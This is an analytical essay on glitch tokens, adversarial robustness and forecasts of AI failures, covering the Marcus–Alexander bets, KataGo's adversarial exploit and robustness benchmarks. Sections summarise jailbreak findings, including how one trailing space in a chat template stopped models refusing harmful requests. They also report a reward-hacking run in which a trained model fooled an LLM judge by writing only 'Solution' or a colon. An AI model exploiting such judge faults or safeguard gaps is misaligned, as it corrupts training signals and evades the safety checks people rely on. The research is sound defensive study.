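McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, but not that the models are incapable of the harder ones. They mostly used simple prompts, and they found that asking GPT-4 to work step by step greatly improved its decoding. They also cite Firestone's warning about unfair comparisons. They could therefore agree with supporters of exclusion that a failure doesn't prove inability, but still disagree about whether to ignore it.

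One defense of adversarial testing is that an ordinary test can hide a weakness. If someone tested decoding only on typical sentences, the model would score well because those sentences are likely ones, and the tester wouldn't find out that it does much worse on unlikely sentences. This would be a case of construct underrepresentation, because the test claims to measure decoding in general but covers only part of it.

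McCoy and colleagues' method also avoids much of the problem with collecting failures. Many adversarial testers search a model's internals for weaknesses, or try inputs until the model fails. McCoy and colleagues instead used the training task to predict which conditions would be difficult, then compared the model's accuracy in those conditions and in easier ones. They also counted the questions the model answered correctly, so their results show how large the weakness is.

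If a tokenizer was built from different text than the model was trained on, researchers can predict before prompting the model that some tokens will fail. A confirmed glitch token is then good evidence of such a mismatch, but poor evidence of how well the model copies text in general. Marcus similarly thinks the general phenomenon matters more than the particular strings.

McCoy and colleagues also considered whether tasks about letters were unfair to models that read tokens. The models reliably spelled their tokens in a test, so the researchers judged the tasks fair. This reasoning works for ordinary words but not for many glitch tokens, which the models can't spell.

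Later results suggest that training models to reason reduces these weaknesses without removing them. The journal version of *Embers of Autoregression* (2024) reports the same general pattern in five models, including Claude 3 and Llama 3. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), tested an early version of OpenAI's o1. The model was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task that had given earlier models trouble. But its accuracy at decoding still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. That version of o1 dates from September 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in 2026.

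### Accidents and real patterns

An input can mislead a model in two ways. It may trigger an artefact, a response that comes only from how developers built the system. Or it may contain a real pattern that the model has learned correctly but applies in the wrong place.

Research on images shows that the second explanation is sometimes right. Firestone describes an experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures of cats until several image-recognition programs classified them as dogs. Each picture passed through a simulation of the human retina before reaching the programs, so changes too fine for people to see were less likely to work. The altered cats also looked somewhat like dogs to people, who tended to call them dogs when they saw them only briefly. Firestone adds that people might also recognise the patterns in some finer alterations if their eyes could detect them.

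" SolidGoldMagikarp" looks much more like an artefact. Nothing in the string suggests "distribute", and the problem disappeared from OpenAI's newer chatbots when the company changed the tokenizer. The unfinished message that confused Claude Opus 5 is closer to a real pattern. In ordinary text, a document often follows the words "see the below", so continuing with one is a reasonable prediction, though a bad reply to a user. The model had apparently read the words correctly, so the argument that it never received the task doesn't apply.

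## Do these failures fade as models become more capable?

Some of these failures do fade. Chatbots now make far fewer mistakes on easy plain-language questions than they did in 2022. But people who search for a system's weaknesses keep finding them, even in a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Glitch tokens depend more on a model's vocabulary than on its capability.

A forecast that counts both everyday errors and glitch inputs can hide progress on everyday errors. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a critic in 2028 can find three everyday questions that chatbots consistently get wrong, and a 95% chance that the critic can find three glitch strings. If either kind of error counts, the forecast has to be at least 95%. If chatbots improved enough to lower the first figure to 5%, the combined forecast would hardly move, and its readers would miss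 the progress. Someone who saw only the forecast about everyday questions, however, might wrongly assume that chatbots had become hard to break.

### What Alexander and Marcus disagreed about

In June 2022, eight months before his forecast about Marcus, Alexander argued in *My Bet* that larger models tend not to make the silly errors that smaller ones make. He described a repeating cycle. A company releases an impressive AI, and a critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at something trivial. A year or two later, a bigger model of the same kind succeeds at that task, and the critic finds a slightly harder one that it fails.

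Alexander tested this by putting questions from Marcus's lists, in their original wording, to the latest version of GPT-3. He also tried similar questions, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the published ones. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the newer version got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. Of six that the first GPT-3 had failed, it got four clearly right. For example, it could say where someone's clothes were after a trip to the dry cleaner's, which the first GPT-3 could not.

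Some of the remaining errors disappeared when Alexander changed the wording. In one prompt, someone left their keys in a pub and went home, and the text ended with "My keys are now". GPT-3 put the keys in the person's purse, which is a natural way to continue a story. When Alexander asked directly where the keys were, it answered that they were on the table in the bar.

Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But he thought the general weakness would remain even after models got the specific examples right, because they still didn't understand how the world works. His criticisms had been about whole kinds of reasoning, such as physical and social reasoning, and he saw no sign that a larger model had mastered any of them. He offered to bet that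 he and his frequent co-author Ernest Davis would find many failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. He allowed that they might find fewer glaring errors per attempt and need longer prompts.

The two men largely agreed that the average-case score was rising, but they disagreed about what it meant that a determined critic could still find failures.

Davis pointed out a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander repeated only the questions that the older model got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed if the newer model had become worse at others. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The second model will get about 16 of the first model's 20 failures right, so a test that repeats only those 20 questions would seem to show great progress. It would miss the roughly 16 questions that the first model got right and the second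 gets wrong.

Davis then compared the two versions of GPT-3 on the full set of questions he and Marcus had written, and found a much smaller improvement than Alexander had. The newer version gave fewer absurd answers and corrected some old errors, but made some new ones.

### How the image bet ended

Alexander's post was also about a $100 bet with a reader called Vitor. Image generators of the time often mixed up the parts of a complicated request, so that an astronaut might wear the lipstick meant for a fox. Alexander bet that the best model could follow such requests by June 2025. They agreed on five prompts, with ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one image was right in every detail.

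In September 2022 he announced that he had already won, but professional image raters gave the model only one prompt out of five. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* records how the scores changed:

| Date | Model | Prompts correct, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander's own rating) |
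| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

GPT-4o succeeded on its first attempt at every prompt, and the judge agreed that Alexander had won. The rule was generous, however, because a model that draws a scene correctly only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Alexander's later forecast about Marcus instead counts an error only if a model fails more than half the time.

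Marcus conceded the bet in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* but denied that image generators had mastered the general skill. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He also suspected that developers could have trained their models on the bet's prompts, which had been public for three years. That is possible, but GPT-4o had evidently learned more than the five published scenes, because it also drew one of Marcus's new prompts correctly: a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

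Marcus predicted that failures obvious even to a teenager would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander, whose own forecast can be checked at almost the same time, gave Marcus only a 30% chance of being right.

### Evidence that capability and robustness come apart

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest in which forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks. The table compares their predictions for 30 June 2022 with the results.

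| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack (small pictures altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Progress exceeded the forecasts in maths, knowledge and video recognition, and fell short only in robustness. The maths and knowledge results were above the ranges that forecasters had given a 90% probability. The robustness result was within its range, less than four points below the forecast.

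The maths result also depended on timing. A new model, Minerva, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts closed. If its developers had published a day later, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic about maths.

Capability does not always beat expectations either. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the best model had reached 74.5% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, whereas the well-known AI 2027 scenario had predicted 85%. Steinhardt's contest therefore shows that capability and robustness can progress at different speeds, but not that robustness is always slower.

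Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked at the question across many models at once. They wanted to know which safety tests measure something different from general capability, and their tests included several of robustness. They first gave each model a single capability score, based on a dozen ordinary benchmarks:

$$\text{Capability}_i = \sum_j w_j\, b_{ij}$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is model *i*'s score on benchmark *j*, rescaled so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. A standard statistical method chooses the weights $w_j$ so that the total captures as much of the variation between models as possible. For chat models, the total captured about 71% of that variation.

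They then ranked the models by capability and by each robustness test, and measured the correlation between the capability ranking and each robustness ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and –100% means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions that fooled earlier language models | 81.5% |
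| AdvGLUE | Questions with typos, rewording or irrelevant sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Questions with stronger changes to the words | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts people wrote to get past safeguards | –31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreak prompts that another AI wrote | –42.8% |
| GCG | Strings of tokens computed to get past safeguards | –28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
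| PGD | Photographs with tiny changes computed to fool the model | –41.8% |

The results for ANLI and AdvGLUE support Alexander. Both benchmarks use questions collected or altered to defeat particular models, and more capable models later did better on them. The typos and extra sentences in AdvGLUE seem to have made little difference to this pattern, since the correlation for the unaltered questions was 61.7%. So a fixed set of trick questions can become a fairly ordinary test of ability as models improve.

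The negative correlations are harder to interpret. The jailbreak results reflect safety training as well as competence. The PGD results are closer to the subject of glitch inputs because the model fails at a harmless task. But all 63 image models in that comparison had been specially trained to resist attacks, which can reduce accuracy on normal pictures, so the correlation doesn't show that greater ability makes a model easier to fool.

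### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

The clearest case of high capability with poor robustness comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that researchers trained only to beat KataGo. This opponent usually won, although amateurs could easily beat it.

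The opponent lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't react to the danger until it is too late. People can learn to spot this trap quite easily. One of the researchers learned to set it without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs. So once someone has found a weakness of this kind, others can exploit it with no special tools.

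Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations of the game. Researchers measure this search in "visits", and KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against the improved programs. The table shows how often the attackers won with the ring strategy.

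| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, with no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on examples of the attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on further examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| A version trained through nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

KataGo's developer made the first defence, adding positions from the attack to the program's training from December 2022. The updated program defended well against the original attacker, but after Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, it found variants that worked. To a human player, these variants look much like the original attack and are about as easy to avoid. Another attacker used a completely different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and won 91% of its games when KataGo had 512 visits per move.

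For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and its attacker in turn, so that each learned to beat the latest version of the other. The final program almost always beat the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. The third defence used a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, but the ring strategy still worked.

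The attackers won less often when KataGo could examine more positions, and one became much less effective. But KataGo was still vulnerable at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the number needed for superhuman play. The defences also had some effect, since the win rates in the table are all well below the original 97%.

An attacker in these experiments could query KataGo's network without limit and play a huge number of practice games. Marcus would have far fewer attempts at a chatbot, so the KataGo results are better evidence of what a determined attacker can do than of what a critic will find in an afternoon. The newest program in the study also dates from May 2024.

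*When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports a similar weakness in much simpler programs that learned by playing against themselves. An attacker took away some of their legal moves during small card games and other tasks. In one family of poker games, removing carefully chosen moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones when the game had 50 possible states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. Longer training did not help the programs recover. These results are only loosely relevant to chatbots, because removing moves changes the game itself, while a ring of stones or a glitch token leaves the task unchanged.

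Language models show some of the same pattern. Even with extra reasoning, o1 still decoded unlikely sentences less accurately than likely ones, and remarks about cats still misled reasoning models in 2025. Rabanser and colleagues found in 2026 that reliability had improved much less than capability. Robustness may have improved, but the form of the input still affects how well models perform, even when they reason for longer.

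### Trick questions that newer models can answer

SimpleBench is a better guide to everyday mistakes. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations, and misleading wording, none of which require specialist knowledge. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark's designers meant the questions to be hard for the models of the time but fairly easy for people.

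In 2024 SimpleBench reported that leading models scored below 50%. The later scores come from SimpleBench's page *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, an earlier version of that page, and *SimpleBench* (2026), the browser company Tabbit's record of the leaderboard on 8 September 2026.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
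| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| – | Nine people without specialist knowledge | 83.7% |

In about two years, the best model score more than doubled and passed the human average. The lead over people is too small to mean much, because the human average comes from only 225 answers, 25 from each of nine participants. That gives a margin of error of about five percentage points even if all nine were equally able. The models' improvement over the two years is far larger than that margin.

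As with Humanity's Last Exam, part of the early rise may come from how the designers chose the questions. This can't easily explain the rise from 76.4% to 86.6%, because both models came out long after the test. Marcus's objection about published prompts is also weaker here, since most of SimpleBench's questions have stayed private.

A newer model can score lower than an older one. Aigazine reported that GPT-5.2 scored 45.8%, compared with 61.6% for the older GPT-5 Pro. This may not be a true step backwards, because "Pro" models are more expensive versions that do more computing for each answer. Still, it is the kind of drop Davis warned about, and a tester could see it only by giving the new model the whole test.

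A model that scores 86.6% gets about 27 of every 200 questions wrong. Marcus needs only three questions that a model fails at least half the time, and those 27 may include enough of them. But the people in the study also got about 16% of their answers wrong, and the market's rule requires questions that an average teenager could certainly answer, so some of the models' remaining failures would not qualify.

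Users' experiences are also mixed. One forum user found that the small tricks that used to break GPT-3 no longer worked on GPT-5. Another, a programmer, wrote in January 2026 that language models still made an extremely elementary mistake about once a day. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 insisted there was no way to thicken the lines of an icon, then explained how to do it when the programmer objected. These are only anecdotes, but they are compatible, since a model can answer all the famous trick questions and still make an occasional elementary mistake in a day's work.

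### Three trends to forecast separately

Plain-language blunders are becoming rarer, but it doesn't follow that a critic will be unable to find three of them. Suppose a model consistently fails a fraction *f* of easy questions, and a critic tries *n* of them at random. The expected number of failures is $\lambda = nf$, and the chance of finding at least three is approximately

$$P(\text{at least 3}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right).$$

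A critic who tries 10,000 questions is almost certain to find a failure in a model that fails one in 1,000, but has about a 63% chance with a better model that fails one in 10,000. If the critic uses software to try 100,000 questions, success is almost certain again. The average-case score has risen from 99.9% to 99.99%, but the critic's chances depend on whether models improve faster than the search for their mistakes. A critic who concentrates on known weak spots, such as questions about pictures, could succeed with far fewer attempts.

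Failures under deliberate attack show no such steady decline. Developers can usually defend against an attack they know about, but KataGo's history suggests that a new variant may take little effort to find. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to attack could rise or fall between versions of a model, depending on the type of harm. In *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs* (2025), Marcus predicts an endless list of weaknesses that developers will never be able to patch completely. His main examples involve people retraining a model on misleading data rather than giving it an odd input, so they only indirectly support a forecast about chatbot inputs.

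Glitch tokens still occur in 2026 models, and their number depends only weakly on model size. Tang and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3.1 that allow a rough comparison, because they share a vocabulary and the larger has almost nine times as many weights. The larger version had 28% fewer glitch tokens in total, but only 14% fewer that it couldn't repeat. OpenAI's tokenizer changes have had more effect, removing old glitch tokens and introducing new ones. How common these failures are in 2028 will depend mainly on whether developers clean up their vocabularies or repair the bad tokens, which they could do without making their models more capable.

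## When should failures on glitch inputs count?

Failures on glitch inputs should count when the rarity of the input gives no protection. An average-case score can safely ignore a string that almost nobody sends, but it becomes misleading if someone profits from sending that string, if the model grades other models' work, or if the model acts unsupervised on data that contains the string.

People who favour exclusion say all of these cases justify a separate robustness test but don't require changing the capability score. This reply often works, but it fails when the separate test would miss the problem, when nobody acts on its result, or when the glitch corrupts the capability scores themselves.

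### When someone gains from the failure

Suppose an insurer uses a chatbot to screen a million claims a year, and one ordinary claim in a million happens to contain a string that makes the chatbot wrongly approve it. The average-case score predicts one such mistake a year. But if people who know the string put it in 100 false claims, the chatbot approves all 100.

Let *f* be the failure rate on ordinary claims and *q* the share of claims from people who know how to cause the failure and want to. The overall failure rate is

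$$F = (1-q)f + q.$$

With *f* at one in a million and *q* at 100 in a million, the chatbot makes about 101 wrong approvals a year. If the developer cuts *f* to one in ten million but the known string still works, the total only falls to about 100. The average-case score would show a tenfold improvement, but the insurer would hardly notice a difference. The earlier arithmetic for average scores assumed a fixed share of prompts with a glitch token, but here that share rises as soon as people can make money from the failure.

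Rare strings are harder to find. Someone trying claims at random would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of hitting a one-in-a-million failure. But the search may be much shorter for an open model, because anyone can use its embeddings to find tokens that look under-trained. One person can also tell everyone else the result. Similarly, a human player learned the trick that beats KataGo from a trained program.

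Deliberate attacks can also expose faults that affect honest users. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, describes adversarial examples as signs of model weaknesses that matter beyond attacks. Under robustness, it covers small disturbances that the system should handle correctly, such as typing errors. For inputs that nobody would expect the system to process sensibly, the test is whether the system intercepts them. By that standard, the insurer's chatbot should correctly read a claim with an odd product code, but it only needs to flag a claim full of random characters.

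Those who favor excluding glitch inputs can reply that the insurer needs an attack test, and that it is still useful to know how well the chatbot assesses honest claims. Both points are right, but the attack test has to use inputs chosen to make the chatbot fail, because a chatbot could get full marks on the rewording test of Rabanser and colleagues and still approve every false claim.

The insurer also has to reject a chatbot that gets a bad attack score. Averaging that score with the capability score could let a very capable chatbot pass anyway. Rabanser and colleagues avoid a similar problem by keeping rule violations out of their overall reliability score and treating safety as a separate condition that a system has to meet. An average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

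### When a model grades other models

Many benchmarks include questions whose answers a simple program can't mark, because a correct answer can take many forms. Developers often have a language model mark them instead ("LLM-as-a-judge"). They also use such judges in training, where each verdict becomes a reward that makes similar answers more or less likely.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run of this kind that went wrong. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a correct reference answer and rewarded those that matched. The model in training ended up writing fewer than 30 tokens per answer, often just an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking these answers as correct.

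The researchers then tested how common the fault was. They chose ten responses that contained no answer, so any "yes" from a judge was a false positive. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were openings like "Solution", some in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. They gave these responses to various judges, along with questions and reference answers from five benchmarks, which ranged from school arithmetic to olympiad problems and general knowledge.

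The table compares the results with the same judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a human-checked test of ordinary marking. The highest rate is for the worst combination of response and benchmark.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary marking | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
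| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM 7B (the researchers' own) | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The six judges are within about three percentage points of each other on ordinary marking, but their average false-positive rates range from 0.1% to 80.6%. Someone who chose a judge by its average-case score could easily pick one that accepts a blank answer.

A colon is common in every model's training data, so it is not a glitch token. It still fits the definition of a glitch input, because the judge responds to the form of an answer with no content. "Solution" is a less clear case, since many real answers begin with it.

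The fault can do damage even when nobody intends an attack. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" as the answer to 90.9% of the olympiad problems. If a model in training can solve 30% of them, it earns an average reward of 0.30 for real attempts and 0.91 for writing "Solution", so training will favour writing that word.

The same fault can inflate a benchmark score. A model might answer half of a set of school maths questions correctly and, because of a software error, return a blank space for another fifth. Its true score would be 50%. Qwen2.5-72B accepted a blank space as correct for 89% of such questions, so using it as the judge would give a score of about 68%.

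Zhao and colleagues found an effective remedy. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 marking examples, had GPT-4o mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually introduced the problem without solving it. They labelled these fragments as wrong answers, added them to the original examples, and trained two judges on the result. The average false-positive rate was 0.1% for the smaller judge and 0.8% for the larger. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added examples, so the judges had not simply memorised which strings to reject.

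Simpler remedies were less reliable. Having a judge reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of the 7B version from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge worked very well for school maths but much less well for general questions, which a judge often can't mark without seeing them. Using a bigger judge didn't help. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion weights marked accurately with fairly few false positives, and the false-positive rate rose again in the largest ones.

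None of the judges in the table dates from 2026, so the results don't show how the newest models would do, but older judges are still used. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to mark a benchmark of factual questions and to supply rewards in training. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found language models a workable alternative to human markers for basic checks of quality and security, but did not examine whether the judges could resist manipulation.

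Supporters of exclusion can attribute these failures to the judge, and they would be right that evaluators should test it separately. But if evaluators leave the failures out when they choose a judge, its errors reappear in the capability score of every model it marks. Anyone who wants clean capability scores, including supporters of exclusion, therefore has a strong reason to count glitch failures against the judge.

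### When nobody checks the output

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Tang and colleagues warn that a glitch string in a product name, a database field or a name in computer code can cause an error that spreads to later steps.

Suppose an agent restocks a shop that sells 50,000 products, and its model misreads one product's name as another's. The agent orders the wrong product, emails the supplier about it, and writes the wrong name into the stock records. The wrong name is made of ordinary tokens, so the next program to use the records reads it correctly and detects no error.

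Repeating the task, a common safeguard, wouldn't catch a consistent misreading. If a model makes a random error in 10% of runs, the majority of five independent runs will be wrong less than 1% of the time, but all five will fail if the model misreads a token every time.

A broader set of reliability tests might seem more likely to catch it. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents built on models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 research and office tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail at random with a probability of 20%. They grouped their twelve measures under four headings:

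| Dimension | What it covers | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way | Low for all models, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives faults, new data formats and rewording | Most models coped with faults and formats, but many did worse after rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Confidence became more accurate overall, but on the research tasks it was no better at separating successes from failures |
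| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks the rules of the task | Recent models broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

A glitch token could slip through most of these measures. Consistency of outcome, for example, is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2,$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent completes task *t*. A task that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that misreads the same product name every time is therefore perfectly consistent.

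The rewording test would probably miss the problem too. A tester who rephrases "reorder this product" will keep the product's name, so the agent fails both before and after. Changing the data format might expose a glitch token by accident, because it can involve renaming fields. The predictability measures are more likely to catch the problem, since an agent that misreads a name is likely to report high confidence in a wrong result.

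So evaluators who test glitch inputs separately have to include the strings that the agent will encounter. The shop could have the model copy each of its 50,000 product names before letting the agent place orders. Developers could also look for bad tokens earlier. Alqahtani and colleagues recommend checking vocabularies for anomalies and say that current practice overlooks under-trained embeddings.

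Failures on glitch inputs matter more when no person reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. A shopkeeper who approves each order, for example, may catch a wrong product before the agent buys it. They also point out that the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. A catastrophic fault that occurred once in a million hours would exceed that limit a thousandfold.

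A separate test with suitable strings addresses most of this objection. It is not enough if a developer presents the capability score as evidence that the agent can run the shop's ordering unattended, because that job includes reading the shop's own product names.

When an evaluation has to establish the most a model could do, unusual inputs that raise its performance matter as much as those that lower it. The evaluator can't leave inputs that raise performance to a robustness test, because the model's maximum performance is itself a measure of capability.

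### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it calls high-risk to be robust. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides whether someone can get a loan. The requirement depends on how a system is used, so an insurer or employer can't assume a chatbot meets it just because the underlying model does well on general benchmarks.

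Article 15 of the Act treats accuracy and robustness separately. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use it. A further paragraph covers outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses, and requires the provider to take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make the model fail.

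A glitch string in a job application could fall under either of the last two duties. If the model misreads the name of an applicant's former employer, the question is whether the system is resilient to errors. If an applicant adds a string to get a better rating, the paragraph on outside interference probably applies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also separates adversarial from non-adversarial robustness, and describes Article 15 as focusing on how a deployed system behaves when someone tries to interfere with it.

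These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU set these later dates in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The amending law, as published on EUR-Lex, leaves the wording of Article 15 unchanged.

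Some systems may escape the duties for much longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using a recruitment system from early 2027 without its provider ever having to meet Article 15. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

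The Act also doesn't specify how robust a system must be. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level and tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between the legal terms and those of machine-learning research. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checking robustness with stress tests that use extreme loads or unusual cases, and with deliberate faults in conditions close to real use. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions for providers, including which technical measures keep a system accurate and robust throughout its life.

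The EU AI Act supports the excluder's view that accuracy and robustness need separate measures, but a provider of a high-risk system can't measure only accuracy. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists a related duty to include information about robustness and its limits in the instructions for use. A provider could leave glitch inputs out of its accuracy figure if it explained the measure, but it would probably still have to tell customers about any known weakness to such inputs.

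## Where does a glitch end and an ordinary hard question begin?

No sharp line separates a glitch from an ordinary hard question. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is clearly a glitch, and a question about where someone left their keys clearly isn't, but many failures lie somewhere between them. The seven cases below run roughly from the purest glitch to the plainest question:

1. An under-trained token, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp".
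2. A meaningless string that a program found by trying tokens until a model misbehaved.
3. A stray space in the hidden text around a user's message.
4. An irrelevant sentence in a maths problem, such as CatAttack's remark about cats.
5. "How many r's are in strawberry?"
6. A trick question, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away.
7. A long but simple puzzle, such as the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks.

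"Strawberry" is the hardest to place. A child might ask the question, yet tokens are part of the reason that models get it wrong.

### One extra space

Before a message reaches the model, a chatbot's software usually puts it into a chat template, a fixed text with general instructions and labels for each speaker. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) report that they discovered, through an error in another experiment, that one space at the end of this template could change a model's behaviour. They then gave various models 100 requests that a chatbot should refuse and counted the replies that contained no refusal.

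| Model | Normal template | With one extra space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

The space did not have this effect on Claude 3.5 or GPT-3.5, though some other single characters did.

A space on its own is a rare token because tokenizers normally join a space to the word after it. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 web documents through six tokenizers, and in five of them, a lone space came before a number at least 96% of the time. With the extra space, Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral usually began their replies with a number, as if starting a list, instead of refusing. This doesn't explain every case, since ChatGLM also refused less often but rarely began with a number.

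Users can't add this space by typing a message, but a developer could add it by mistake, which would affect every user of the product. A similar fault can occur when people ask a model to continue a text. If the text ends with "The dog" and a space, the model has to continue with "eats", although the training data nearly always had " eats" as one token. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) calls this the prompt boundary problem and describes it as a common complaint.

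### Why models miscount the letters in "strawberry"

GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", so the model receives three numbers and no letters. To count the r's, it must have learned in training that "raw" contains one and "berry" contains two, and it must then add them.

The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" became popular in mid-2024. In an exchange from that August, quoted in Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"*, ChatGPT answered two. When the user spelled out the word and counted three, ChatGPT called this a clever way of splitting the word but still answered two.

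The problem affected many words, not just one. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) had eight models count every letter in each of 10,000 words. Most models made a mistake in more than half of the words, and GPT-4o, the best of them, did so in 17%. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested the easier task of counting one letter at a time. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, and the average for seven models was 77%.

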